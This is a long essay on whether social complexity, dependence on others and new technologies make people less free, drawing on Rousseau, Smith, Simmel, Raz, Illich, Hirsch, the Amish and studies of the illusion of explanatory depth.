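In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued that thousands of people can live together without kings or bureaucrats. This was part of their wider argument that people have lost the freedoms to move away, to disobey and to reshape their societies. Their examples include the Trypillia mega-sites in Ukraine, from around 4000 BC. The largest had more than a thousand houses arranged in rings, and archaeologists have found no palaces or royal tombs there. Mohenjo-daro had drains and a large public bath but no obvious palace. In Teotihuacan, builders turned from giant pyramids to well-made apartment compounds around AD 300, which came to house most of the population.

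Critics dispute both the evidence and the conclusions drawn from it. Some archaeologists think people occupied the Ukrainian sites for only part of the year, or that far fewer lived there at once than the number of houses suggests. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2021) objected that Graeber and Wengrow too readily treat a lack of evidence for rulers as evidence that there were none. Teotihuacan's earlier builders sacrificed scores of people at one of its pyramids, which suggests somebody held great power there for a time. The historian Walter Scheidel (2022) argued that even if some exceptions are real, farming still tended to lead to hierarchical states in the long run.

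The house studies partly support Graeber and Wengrow. Duffy and colleagues cite research showing that inequality at the Trypillia sites fell as the largest of them grew. Feinman and colleagues count Teotihuacan and Mohenjo-daro among the collectively governed cities with low inequality. But their list also includes Athens, where citizens shared power among themselves while holding many thousands of people as slaves. A city with modest houses and no king can still subject much of its population to severe domination.

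These examples make it hard to argue that every large settlement needs a ruler. They do not show that large settlements without rulers were free of domination, and they provide little evidence about societies of millions of people.

### Complexity or government?

Modern states are far more complex than any ancient city, but they differ greatly in how much inequality they allow. According to OECD figures, incomes before taxes and benefits had a Gini coefficient of about 0.5 in both Finland and the United States around 2019. After income taxes and cash benefits, the coefficient was about 0.27 in Finland and 0.39 in the United States. Public social spending averages about a fifth of national income across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, and comes to about 30 per cent in Finland and France.

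These figures make redistribution from rich to poor look larger than it is. Pensioners often have little market income, so part of the reduction comes from people receiving money they paid in earlier. Wealth is also far more unequal than income, even in generous welfare states. Estimates of Sweden's Gini coefficient for wealth are often above 0.8. Still, Finland and the United States have similar technology and a similar range of occupations, so complexity can't explain why one redistributes so much more than the other.

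Redistribution on this scale is a product of complexity. A band of foragers can share meat by custom, but a country of five million needs tax offices, records and courts. These offices have ranks, and their staff have power over other people. Complexity does seem to require some hierarchy, because no society of millions has managed without it. Whether officials can act at will depends on the form of government, including whether courts can overrule them and voters can remove their superiors.

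Great inequality and unchecked power are therefore better blamed on particular governments and systems of property than on complexity itself. But complexity makes bad government more dangerous, because it gives rulers more to take and better means of taking it. In the GINI data, settlements with several levels of government above them ranged from nearly equal to extremely unequal, while villages that governed themselves rarely became as unequal as Babylon.

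## Does depending on many other people make a person less free?

People in a complex society depend on others even if no tyrant rules them. A bus driver relies on farmers, pharmacists, electricians and an employer, and any of them could let her down. Some philosophers have seen this dependence as a mild form of slavery. Others have argued that people became freer when they came to depend on many people instead of a few.

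### Iron and corn

Jean-Jacques Rousseau made the best-known case against dependence in *A Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755). He imagined a long period when people lived in huts, wore skins and made their own bows and fishing boats. They attempted only what one person could do alone, and he thought this was the happiest time in human history. In his account, it ended with metalworking and farming, because smiths needed other people to feed them and farmers came to need iron. Once one person needed another's help, Rousseau wrote, equality disappeared, and slavery soon followed.

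He thought this harmed the powerful as well as the weak. The rich needed services and the poor needed assistance, so each person became "in some degree a slave", even while being someone else's master. People also had to persuade others that helping them was worthwhile, which rewarded flattery and deceit.

Rousseau added that comforts can trap people, since the first conveniences soon stopped giving pleasure but people were miserable when they lost them. Anna, the potter who trades with Ben, could be trapped in a similar way. At first, if Ben refuses to trade, she can go back to making all her own baskets and will be only one pot worse off. But if she buys every basket from him for twenty years, she may forget how to weave, and Ben can then charge her much more.

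Rousseau admitted that his history was partly conjecture, and it is probably wrong. Foragers rely on one another for meat, childcare and protection, and there is no good evidence that people ever managed alone. But his argument about dependence can hold even if the history is wrong, and he later made it more precise.

In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, Rousseau held that depending on people damages freedom but depending on things does not. A farmer who loses his crop to frost may go hungry, but he hasn't had to obey or flatter anyone. Rousseau thought law could make society more like nature in this respect. If nobody had the power to break the law, people would depend on fixed rules instead of one another's wishes. His main objection was therefore to being subject to another person's will, and people can sometimes avoid that without becoming self-sufficient.

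### A hundred customers

Adam Smith believed that commerce had already freed many people from this kind of dependence. In Book III of *The Wealth of Nations*, he described a great landowner in a country without foreign trade or fine manufactures. The landowner has far more food than his household can eat and nothing to exchange it for, so he feeds hundreds of followers, who have to obey him. His tenants are almost as dependent. In the Scottish Highlands, a family might pay only a sheep or half a crown for land that supported them all year, but the landlord could evict them whenever he liked. One Highland landlord, Cameron of Lochiel, collected no more than £500 a year in rent, yet he led 800 of his people into the rebellion of 1745.

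When merchants began to offer luxuries, landowners spent their wealth on themselves. Smith wrote that a lord might buy a pair of diamond buckles for the price of feeding a thousand men for a year, and so lose his power over those men. The money still helped support miners, craftsmen and merchants, but each got only a small part of his living from it. A tradesman might have a hundred or a thousand customers. If he has a hundred who spend equally, losing one costs him 1 per cent of his sales, while a follower whose lord dismisses him loses his whole living.

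Having many customers makes a tradesman more independent because he can lose one and still sell to the others. His suppliers may be harder to replace. A baker with a hundred customers still needs flour, and if there is only one mill nearby, the miller can close the bakery by refusing to sell to him. Each additional essential supplier can make the baker less independent, so the number of people someone depends on is a poor measure of how free that person is.

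Some people also lost a great deal in gaining the freedom Smith described. Landowners who wanted more money dismissed their followers and removed many tenants to create larger farms. The tenants who stayed could get long leases, which made them independent of the landlord. Those who were removed no longer had to obey him, but they had lost their land.

The German sociologist Georg Simmel made a similar argument in *Philosophy of Money* (1900). He agreed that modern people depend on far more people than medieval peasants did. But the peasants depended on particular people whom they could not replace, whereas a city dweller can easily find another grocer. Simmel compared a vassal with a serf. Even if both owed the same services, the vassal was much freer because he could change his lord, and a wage worker has a similar advantage over a slave.

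Simmel did not claim that this freedom made workers better off. Slave-owners had a financial reason to keep their slaves fit, but an employer who can easily replace a sick worker may have little reason to look after them. The feeling of freedom also may not last. The writer David Auerbach, in *Georg Simmel's Philosophy of Money*, quotes Simmel's remark that what we regard as freedom is often only a change of obligations. People feel relief when an old obligation ends, until the new one begins to tire them.

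Karl Marx had already made a stronger objection in *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849). A worker can leave any particular employer, he argued, but someone who lives by selling labour cannot leave employers as a class. Being able to change jobs helps a worker escape a cruel boss, but it helps much less if every employer offers the same long hours and low pay, unless the worker can live on savings or unemployment benefits.

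### Room to be different

Durkheim, in the preface to *The Division of Labour in Society*, asked why individuals become more autonomous while depending more on society. He answered that specialisation changes what holds a society together. In simple societies, he thought, people stay together because they share beliefs and customs, so anyone who thinks differently weakens the bond. He called this mechanical solidarity. In complex societies, people stay together because they do different things and need one another. A surgeon, for example, can help a farmer only because she has learned things the farmer doesn't know. Durkheim called this bond organic solidarity, and argued that it requires each person to have a sphere of action of their own.

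Durkheim used changes in law as evidence. He believed that simple societies mainly punish offences against shared beliefs, while complex societies have many more laws for settling disputes and repairing damage. Anthropologists have since criticised his data. A society can also have many occupations without people having much freedom to choose between them, as in a caste system. Durkheim recognised this and called the division of labour "forced" when people have to take work that does not suit them. He counted unequal starting conditions as a kind of force, so his argument does not imply that every specialised society makes people free.

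Simmel thought individuality also comes from belonging to several groups that overlap only partly. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* contrasts this with membership of a medieval guild. A guild might belong to a larger association, but its members joined only through the guild, so belonging to the association did little to distinguish them from one another. Modern people can join each group separately, and these groups often cut across family, town and nation.

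Suppose a town has ten trades, ten churches and ten clubs, and everyone belongs to one of each. If every trade has its own church and club, there are only ten possible combinations, compared with 1,000 if people choose each group separately. Choosing separately also means that someone whose church expels her keeps her colleagues and her club. But her groups may make conflicting demands, and none of them can tell her how to reconcile those demands.

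In *The Metropolis and Mental Life*, Simmel (1903) argued that small communities watch their members closely because they need unity to survive. He thought a modern person would find life in an ancient or medieval small town suffocating. People in a large city have more freedom partly because their neighbours take little interest in them, but the same indifference can make a city cold and lonely. City life also imposes a strict timetable. Simmel wrote that if all of Berlin's watches went wrong in different ways, even by only an hour, the confusion would disrupt the city's economy for some time.

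John Stuart Mill valued variety because he thought people need it to develop their abilities. *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of his *On Liberty* (1859), quotes the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that individuality requires freedom and "a variety of situations". Mill feared that English life was becoming more uniform, because people of different classes, trades and districts increasingly read, heard and wanted the same things. A society with thousands of occupations seems well placed to provide variety, but many of those occupations may be similar in practice. The working days of an insurance clerk and a software tester, for example, may be more alike than those of a shepherd and a sailor.

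### Autonomy as a demand

The philosopher Joseph Raz set out three conditions for personal autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). People need the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning that other people do not coerce or manipulate them.

Raz used two imaginary cases to explain what makes options adequate. A man trapped in a pit has enough food, but his only choices are trivial ones, such as when to eat and when to sleep. A woman is alone on a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so all her choices are about survival. Raz thought an autonomous person needs both small choices and ones that shape a life. He also thought the options must really differ, so a hundred identical houses do not offer much choice.

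The woman on the island depends on no other person, and nobody interferes with her. She has kept her freedom by Rousseau's standard, but she is not autonomous by Raz's. This difference between the two standards explains much of the disagreement about whether complex societies make people freer. A simple society may protect people from being ordered about but give them fewer ways to live than a complex one.

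Raz held that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, not the largest possible one. Someone who can already choose between twenty good and varied careers may be no more autonomous with forty. So even if complex societies give people more autonomy than simple ones, further complexity may add very little.

Raz also argued that people in modern industrial societies can prosper only if they are autonomous. In these societies, people are expected to choose their own jobs, partners and homes, and changing technology may force them to learn new skills. He accepted that people could live well in a different kind of society, even if custom determined their careers and their parents arranged their marriages. But someone in a modern city who would happily follow her mother's trade may find that it has disappeared.

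Complex societies can therefore both give people autonomy and require them to exercise it. *Dealing with Complexity, Facing Uncertainty* calls this a combination of "freedom of choice and force of choice". It argues that people need norms to help them choose, but that norms imposed from outside can compromise their autonomy. Choosing is also harder for some people than for others. A confident graduate may enjoy comparing careers and pension plans, while someone who struggles to read may make an expensive mistake.

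The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh (2000) objected that people can prosper in a modern society without placing much value on autonomy. He pointed to Asian immigrants in Britain, many of whom had succeeded with the help of close family and community ties. If he is right, Raz's claim is too strong. Relatives can sometimes make or guide the choices people face in modern life, although this leaves people without such relatives worse off.

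### Autonomy among foragers

Studies of foragers contradict Durkheim's belief that simple societies leave little room for individuality. The anthropologist James Woodburn (1982), who worked with the Hadza, called economies like theirs "immediate-return" because people eat most of their food soon after getting it and store very little. Adults can gather food with simple tools and move to another camp if they quarrel, so they do not depend on any particular person for what they need. Men also have hunting weapons that can kill people, so bullying them is dangerous.

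The Hadza do depend on one another for meat. But a hunter has to share a large animal with the camp, and those who eat the meat do not owe him obedience. Woodburn therefore explains their freedom much as Simmel explains freedom in Berlin. In both cases, people depend heavily on others but can manage without any particular one of them.

Peter Gardner found an even stronger emphasis on autonomy among the Paliyans, foragers in southern India. They avoided giving orders, disliked relying heavily on others and usually walked away from conflicts. In a later survey of foragers (1991), Gardner considered several explanations for such autonomy, including pressure from more powerful neighbours. If that pressure explains the Paliyans' autonomy, their way of life is partly a response to more complex societies and may not show how people lived before those societies existed. Woodburn's account also does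 not apply to all foragers, since some store food and have chiefs or even slaves.

Graeber and Wengrow give examples of peoples who had the three freedoms that, in their view, most modern people have largely lost:

- **To leave.** In parts of North America, people could travel far from home and expect hospitality from members of their own clan, even if they spoke a different language.
- **To disobey.** Among the Wendat, a farming people near the Great Lakes, leaders had to persuade others and could not compel them.
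- **To remake social arrangements.** Some peoples of the Great Plains gave a police force power to punish during the annual bison hunt, and took this power away afterwards.

Travellers were free to leave partly because they could depend on strangers to feed them, so in this case dependence increased freedom. Graeber and Wengrow contrast such practical freedoms with legal rights that people may be unable to use, such as the right to travel when they cannot afford the fare. But modern citizens still have some of these practical freedoms. They can resign from a job, move to another city and vote for new laws, though one vote has much less influence than one person's opinion in a small camp.

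Small communities also restrict their members' freedom, even when they have no rulers. The !Kung make fun of a successful hunter's meat to stop him from becoming arrogant. This teasing and the duty to share with relatives help prevent domination, but they do so through constant pressure to conform.

Women often face additional restrictions. !Kung parents traditionally arranged their daughters' first marriages, often to much older men, though a girl who kept resisting could often end the marriage. Tiwi women had less choice. In *The Tiwi of North Australia* (1960), C. W. M. Hart and Arnold Pilling reported that men arranged girls' marriages before the girls were born and that widows had to remarry at once. The freedom to leave is less useful if every nearby camp has the same rules. A woman who does not want to marry may have a better chance of living as she wishes in a large city, where she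 can earn her own money and find friends who approve.

### A smith, a bakery and a power grid

These arguments suggest that dependence threatens freedom when a supplier can refuse to provide something important, nobody else can provide it, and the supplier is accountable to nobody. Demanding ruinous terms counts as refusing. Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) gives similar conditions for domination: dependence, unequal power and the ability to use that power arbitrarily.

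A village smith may be very hard to replace. *That the Division of Labour is Limited*, another chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, explains that remote places have too few customers to support narrow specialists. A nailer who makes 1,000 nails a day, 300 days a year, would produce 300,000 nails, far more than a small Highland community could use in that time. A country smith therefore does every kind of ironwork. If the next forge is two days' walk away, a farmer who quarrels with the smith may have nobody else to mend his plough.

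But the smith also needs the farmer's grain, and he has to live among his customers. If he treats a popular farmer badly, the neighbours may shame him or stop helping him. A family that the village dislikes has much less protection, because the smith may gain approval by refusing to serve them.

Customers have more protection in a competitive market. If one of twenty bakers refuses to serve a woman, she can buy bread from the other nineteen. But this protection fails if all twenty refuse her for the same reason. When segregation was common in the United States, so many hotels and restaurants turned away Black travellers that in 1936 Victor Green began publishing a guide to places that would serve them. These travellers had few alternatives even in towns with many hotels. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited this discrimination and made hotel owners answerable to the courts.

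Competition also gives little protection to someone without money. All twenty bakers may refuse to give her bread, and a twenty-first bakery would not help. She needs an income, which may make her dependent on an employer, a relative or a benefits office. The test then applies to them as well.

An electricity grid is different because a city usually has only one. In some countries, households can choose their electricity supplier, but the power still comes through the same wires. Since they cannot switch to another grid, their freedom depends on whether its operator can refuse service and whom it answers to. Many countries regulate network companies' charges, restrict disconnections and require the companies to connect customers on published terms. Such rules come close to Rousseau's idea of replacing dependence on another person's will with dependence on law.

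A household with these protections may be freer than one of Lochiel's tenants, although it depends on far more people. But if an official can cut off a journalist's electricity without giving a reason, or an engineer can demand a bribe to restore it, the grid becomes a means of domination. Even with a right to complain, a family whose heating needs electricity could spend the whole winter in the cold if an appeal takes six months. A wood stove would let them wait for the decision and make it harder for anyone to force them to pay the bribe.

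## When does a new option become something nobody can refuse?

A family with a wood stove can hold out against a corrupt engineer only if the house has a chimney and somebody nearby sells firewood. If most households switch to electric heating, builders may stop including chimneys and the last wood merchant may close. If that happens, the family can no longer manage without the grid, even though nobody has banned stoves.

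### Illich's two watersheds

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich argued that many industrial systems become unavoidable in this way. He thought such systems pass two turning points, or "watersheds". At the first, new knowledge solves a clear problem and people can measure the benefit. Beyond the second, further growth does more harm than good and the system begins to defeat its own purpose, which Illich later called counterproductivity.

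His main example was medicine. He placed its first watershed around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of effective treatment from a medical graduate. He placed the second in the mid-1950s, by which time he thought doctors were breeding drug-resistant microbes, prolonging the lives of dying patients at great expense, and pushing relatives out of the care of the sick.

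Later evidence does not support Illich on medicine. American life expectancy has risen by about nine years since 1955, and child deaths have kept falling worldwide. Doctors deserve only part of the credit, but it is hard to believe that medicine as a whole was doing more harm than good. Illich also predicted that efforts to feed the hungry would increase starvation by 1985, but the share of people in poor countries who go hungry fell over the following decades.

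His account of how people come to depend on such systems is more convincing. In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls a product. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, people could still drink water. In a radical monopoly, one type of product drives out the ways in which people used to meet the need themselves. Illich thought that cars, whatever their make, had done this in Los Angeles by making it almost impossible to get about on foot or by bicycle.

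Funerals in Mexico show the change at an earlier stage. A generation before Illich wrote, families did everything except dig the grave and bless the body. Then funeral homes opened in the big cities. They had trouble finding customers until they gained control of new cemeteries and began to sell complete packages. When Illich wrote, legislators were starting to make their services compulsory. Housing followed a similar course in some Latin American cities, where poor people were able to build their own homes but officials refused permits to anyone without a plan signed by an architect.

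Some of these rules may have had good reasons, such as preventing disease or roof collapses. Illich objected that people lost the ability to look after themselves and one another, even when the new product was better.

### Less than five miles an hour

Illich's best-known evidence is a calculation about cars. According to *Energy and Equity* (Illich, 1973), the typical American man devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car and travelled 7,500 miles. The hours include driving, sitting in traffic and parking, as well as working to pay for the car, petrol, insurance, tolls, taxes and fines. That works out to about 4.7 miles an hour, not much faster than the three to four miles an hour at which Illich said people walk.

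Illich gives no breakdown of the 1,600 hours, and the figure looks far too high. At an average of 25 miles an hour, driving 7,500 miles takes 300 hours. If parking took another 100, the man would still have spent 1,200 hours earning money for his car. American workers earned about $4 an hour in 1973, so he would have earned about $4,800 in that time, enough to buy a new car nearly every year.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025) found that drivers in the United States averaged 60.4 minutes and 31.1 miles of driving a day in 2024, or 367 hours and about 11,350 miles a year. The cost is harder to estimate. Households spent an average of $12,291 on vehicles, fuel and other motoring expenses in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). With 138 million households and 260 million drivers, this is about $6,520 per driver.

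A new car costs more, at an estimated $12,863 a year according to AAA, the American motoring association (Goma, 2026, *Here's How Much AAA Says It Costs To Own A Car*). The table converts these costs into working time using average hourly pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), which was $38.00 for all private employees and $32.75 for those who were not managers or supervisors. The last row shows a lower wage.

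| Car costs and hourly pay | Hours driving | Hours earning | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per driver, $38.00 | 367 | 172 | 21 mph |
| New car, $38.00 | 367 | 339 | 16 mph |
| New car, $32.75 | 367 | 393 | 15 mph |
| New car, $15.00 | 367 | 858 | 9 mph |

These speeds are somewhat too high, because they leave out income tax and the time people spend looking for parking or waiting at garages. Even so, most drivers are faster than a cyclist, who might average 10 miles an hour on a cheap bicycle. Héran (2012), in *À propos de la vitesse généralisée des transports*, also concluded that motorists are now faster than cyclists by this measure. A low-paid worker with a new car may not be faster, but cars less than five years old account for only about a third of trips.

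Illich also claimed that traffic took up 28 per cent of a rich society's time, compared with 3 to 8 per cent in countries without a transport industry. Based on the figures for average pay, an American driver now devotes 9 to 12 per cent of waking hours to the car. That is more than his figure for countries without a transport industry, but not several times more.

However, an overall speed of 21 miles an hour is useful only if people benefit from travelling so far. The average drive to work in the AAA survey was 16 miles and took 29 minutes. Walking that distance would take about five hours, so someone who sold their car would probably lose their job too. "Cars create distance", Illich wrote. Motorways separate neighbours, and hospitals replace doctors who once came to the house. This argument about distance is stronger than the calculation of overall speed, because it could be true even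 if cars were cheap and fast.

### A town where everyone drives

A simple model shows how people could all choose the faster way to travel and end up with longer journeys. Imagine a town where everyone goes to work on foot or by car, and let x be the share who drive, from 0 to 1. The journey takes:

- **On foot:** 30 + 60x minutes
- **By car:** 15 + 30x minutes

Driving and walking times both rise with the number of drivers, because cars fill the streets and workplaces move further apart. Walkers lose more time than drivers because they also have to wait at crossings and go around car parks.

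If everyone walks, they all get to work in 30 minutes. The first person to buy a car gets there in about 15. Whatever the others do, driving takes half as long as walking, so people who care only about their own travel time will all drive. The journey then takes everyone 15 + 30 = 45 minutes. Anyone who went back to walking would need about 90 minutes.

Suppose 100 people live in the town. The first driver saves nearly 15 minutes but adds 0.6 minutes to each of the other 99 journeys, or about 59 minutes in total. Until half the people drive, drivers are still better off than when everyone walked. After that, everyone is worse off than before the first car arrived, yet no driver can gain by being the only one to stop. This fits Illich's remark that "many more people are against cars than are against driving them".

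The result depends on how strongly drivers affect other people. If driving took only 15 + 10x minutes, everyone would reach work in 25 minutes once they all drove, and the town would have gained from cars. Walking would still take 90 minutes, so people who could not drive, including many who are blind or poor, would be much worse off. If only the walking time changed, to a constant 30 minutes, people would take up driving until half of them drove and both journeys took 30 minutes. Nobody would lose, and anyone could refuse to own a car. An option becomes hard to refuse when other people's use of it harms those who do without it, whether or not everyone ends up worse off.

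The model also assumes that people care only about time, and it leaves out the benefits of a longer journey, such as a larger home or a better job. Andreas Schafer and David Victor (2000) found that people in very different societies, from African villages to American suburbs, spend an average of a little over an hour a day travelling. If so, cars have mostly let people travel further without much changing how long they spend travelling. People gain from this if the distant places are better than the nearby ones they replaced.

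Finally, the model assumes that the townspeople can't agree on a rule. If a toll were introduced before anybody drives, it would only have to be worth slightly more than 15 minutes of a person's time to keep everyone walking. Once they all drive, it would have to be worth about 45 minutes to persuade the first person to walk. Even a complete ban on driving would not restore the 30-minute walk until the workplaces moved back. Illich wanted citizens to set such limits through politics, and he favoured limiting traffic to the speed of a bicycle.

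### Invitations and diplomas

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982) that a new option can be a burden even if the old ones remain. Choosing takes time and information, and people who have a choice can be blamed for how they use it. For example, once doctors can test for a disability before birth, relatives may blame the parents of a disabled child for not having the test, even if the parents never wanted to make that decision.

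They could ignore the test, but other people may treat ignoring it as a choice too. David Velleman (1992) made a similar point about a dinner invitation. Once invited, a guest who could have stayed at home without offending anybody can do so only by turning the host down. Dworkin did not conclude that people are generally better off with fewer choices, since more options often help them get what they want. But more options do not always bring more of the autonomy Raz described.

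In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch explained why some options lose their value as more people take them. He used the term "positional goods" for things whose value to one person depends on how much of them other people have. For example, one person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, they all have the same view as before and are less comfortable.

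Hirsch thought schooling was partly a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much other people have. Suppose 100 people apply for ten good jobs, and employers pick those with the most schooling. A few applicants study for three more years to get ahead, and the rest then do the same to keep up. Together they have spent 300 extra years studying, but there are still only ten good jobs. Someone who doesn't study for the extra three years is now behind the other applicants, even though she knows as much as the people who held those jobs before.

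There is some evidence of this. In 2014, the labour-market firm Burning Glass reported that American employers asked for a bachelor's degree in 65 per cent of advertisements for executive secretaries and assistants, although only 19 per cent of people in those jobs had one. The jobs may have become harder, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Illich thought that discrimination against people without schooling did more than truancy laws to make school compulsory.

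Still, much of what people learn at school is useful whether or not others learn it too. A nurse who can calculate a dose helps her patients even if every other nurse can do the same. Damon Clark and Paco Martorell (2014) compared American students who narrowly passed the exam for a high-school diploma with those who narrowly failed. The two groups later earned much the same, which suggests that employers paid little for the certificate itself. Hirsch's argument therefore applies better to additional qualifications for the same job than to learning to read.

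### A fingerprint for rice

Governments can also make a new option compulsory by closing the old one. Since 2014, Denmark has required residents to receive official letters electronically unless they obtain an exemption. Danish authorities estimated in 2021 that about a fifth of adults found digital services difficult to use.

Some of the best evidence on who loses from such a change comes from the Indian state of Jharkhand, which began requiring people to confirm their identity on a fingerprint reader before collecting subsidised food. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the change in an experiment covering about 15 million recipients, with the areas that switched first chosen at random. The requirement alone did not reduce theft from the programme, but people who had not already registered their identity number with the programme received about 10 per cent less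 than before.

Officials later used the machines' records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Theft then fell sharply, but genuine recipients also received less food. Taxpayers may well have gained, while some of the poorest households lost part of their food.

Keeping the old method open would protect people who can't use the new one, but it becomes more expensive per person as others switch. If an office costs $100,000 a year and serves 10,000 people, that is $10 per person. If only 500 people still use it, the cost rises to $200 per person, and managers have a strong reason to close it. Those 500 are likely to include many of the people who would find the new system hardest to use.

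### Can a society hold back?

Some critics believe that reform cannot solve these problems. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995, claimed that only the destruction of industrial society would restore people's freedom. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) reconstructs Kaczynski's argument in order to criticise it. According to Kaczynski, each new technology solves a pressing problem, so accepting it seems sensible, but together these technologies take away people's control over their lives. He also argued that groups that hold back lose out to groups that do not, and that no society can predict its own development well enough to control it.

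Moen objects that Kaczynski counted the harms of technology but ignored benefits such as antibiotics and sewers. Kaczynski thought people in simple societies could bear disease stoically, but did not expect office workers to bear bureaucracy the same way. He was sure that industrial society would lead either to extinction or to a life like that of domestic animals, even though he believed nobody could predict such things.

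Moen therefore rejects both the conclusion and the violence, but thinks two of the worries are valid. People cannot foresee many of the effects of a new technology, and competition encourages them to adopt it before anyone has worked out how to regulate it. He considers stronger institutions and international cooperation much more promising than revolution.

The Amish show that a group can sometimes refuse what its members could hardly refuse alone. These Christian communities have more than 400,000 members, nearly all in the United States. They live in church districts of roughly 20 to 40 families, each with its own rules, called the *Ordnung*. Ministers, all men, propose changes, and baptised men and women affirm the rules twice a year before communion.

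The Old Order Amish judge a technology mainly by what it might do to family and community life. Most districts forbid members to own cars but allow them to pay for a lift. Many keep telephones out of the house but let several families share one in a shed. These rules work partly because neighbours follow them together. If everyone in a district travels by horse and buggy, church, school and relatives stay close enough to reach that way.

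About 85 per cent or more of Amish children join the church as adults. In Holmes County, Ohio, researchers found that more than 95 per cent joined in one of the stricter groups, compared with about 60 per cent in the more permissive New Order, so giving up technology doesn't seem to be why most leavers go. But leaving is also hard, because Amish schooling normally ends at about 14 and families may shun members who leave after baptism. These rates are therefore only weak evidence that the young people who stay prefer Amish life.

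The evidence on well-being is mixed. Ed Diener and Martin Seligman (2004) listed various groups' average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7. Amish people in Pennsylvania averaged 5.8, the same as a sample of the richest Americans, but those in Illinois averaged only 4.9. A survey of 288 Amish women in Pennsylvania (Miller and colleagues, 2007) found less stress and fewer symptoms of depression than among other women in the state. Strong support from relatives and neighbours may explain the difference just as well as the lack of televisions does.

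Amish life also depends on the society around it. The Amish sell furniture and milk to outsiders, go to modern hospitals, and rely on police and armed forces in which they refuse to serve. They pay income and property taxes, but Congress exempted self-employed members from Social Security in 1965 because their churches look after the old. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed them to end schooling early. Other small groups might be able to opt out in similar ways if the state granted them exemptions. A whole country could not copy all the Amish rules, because some of them work only while other people live differently. For example, the Amish do not own cars, but they pay people who do to drive them.

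## Do people still understand and control the systems they depend on?

An Amish district can discuss the telephone before anyone installs one, because its members know what a telephone does and are few enough to decide together. Most people depend on power grids, banks, drug companies and benefits offices that they have never voted on and could not explain. They may not need to understand these systems if they can rely on others who do, but they need a way to get mistakes corrected.

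### Using other people's knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no single person or office could gather all the knowledge an economy uses. Much of this knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics lose such details because the officials who compile them have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

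Hayek thought that prices let people act on this knowledge without having it. If tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Suppose the price rises from $30 to $36 a kilogram. A can-maker who could replace each kilogram with $33 worth of another coating now does so, while an electronics firm whose only substitute costs $60 keeps buying tin. People save tin where it is cheapest to save, although nobody knows everyone's substitutes. Hayek quoted the philosopher Alfred Whitehead, who held that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do "without thinking about them".

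Prices leave out important information, though. If a smelter poisons a river and pays nothing for the damage, tin is too cheap and its buyers have no reason to use less. Prices also depend on what people can afford, so a poor family's need for heating may count for less than a rich family's wish for a warm swimming pool. And although a can-maker only needs to know that tin costs more, a voter judging a trade policy also needs to know why, which the price doesn't show.

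People also rely on knowledge that prices don't convey, such as a cardiologist's diagnosis. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. A patient needs good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons for the diagnosis, but she may be unable to do the research behind it, judge its quality or even understand it. Hardwig thought that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

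Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one group spent another 60 analysing about a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or a group can know something that none of its members knows.

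People lose some intellectual independence through this reliance. A patient can raise an objection, but only experts can judge whether it is sound, so she may have to drop it even if it still seems right to her. Hardwig allowed that she can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or protecting colleagues. If the best experts disagree, she has no rational way to choose between them. She can check an expert's reputation, but mostly by asking other experts.

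Hardwig's argument is most convincing where failures are quick and obvious, as with pilots and electricians. It is weaker for financial advisers, whose clients may not discover for thirty years that their pension plan was bad.

### How well do people understand a zip?

People who recognise how little they know have a good reason to consult an expert. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people often overrate their understanding of ordinary things. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

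*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

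People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. In two of the original studies, the drop was about half a standard deviation. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for capital cities, film plots or cooking instructions. One possible reason is that people can see the outside of a device and know what it does, and mistake this for knowing how it works. A similar mistake would be less likely with a capital city, because people either remember its name or don't.

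Later experiments found a smaller effect and raised doubts about what causes it. In one experiment from *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 156 people to explain a single device. Their average rating of how well they understood that device fell from 3.47 to 3.11, but their ratings for five devices they had not explained fell slightly more, from 3.47 to 3.03. Ratings also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37, among 172 people who only copied out a description of a bedroom.

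So about half of the drop happened even when people didn't explain anything. The other half seems to come from a general loss of confidence, since trying to explain a helicopter made people less sure they understood zips. A lower second rating also doesn't prove that the first was too high.

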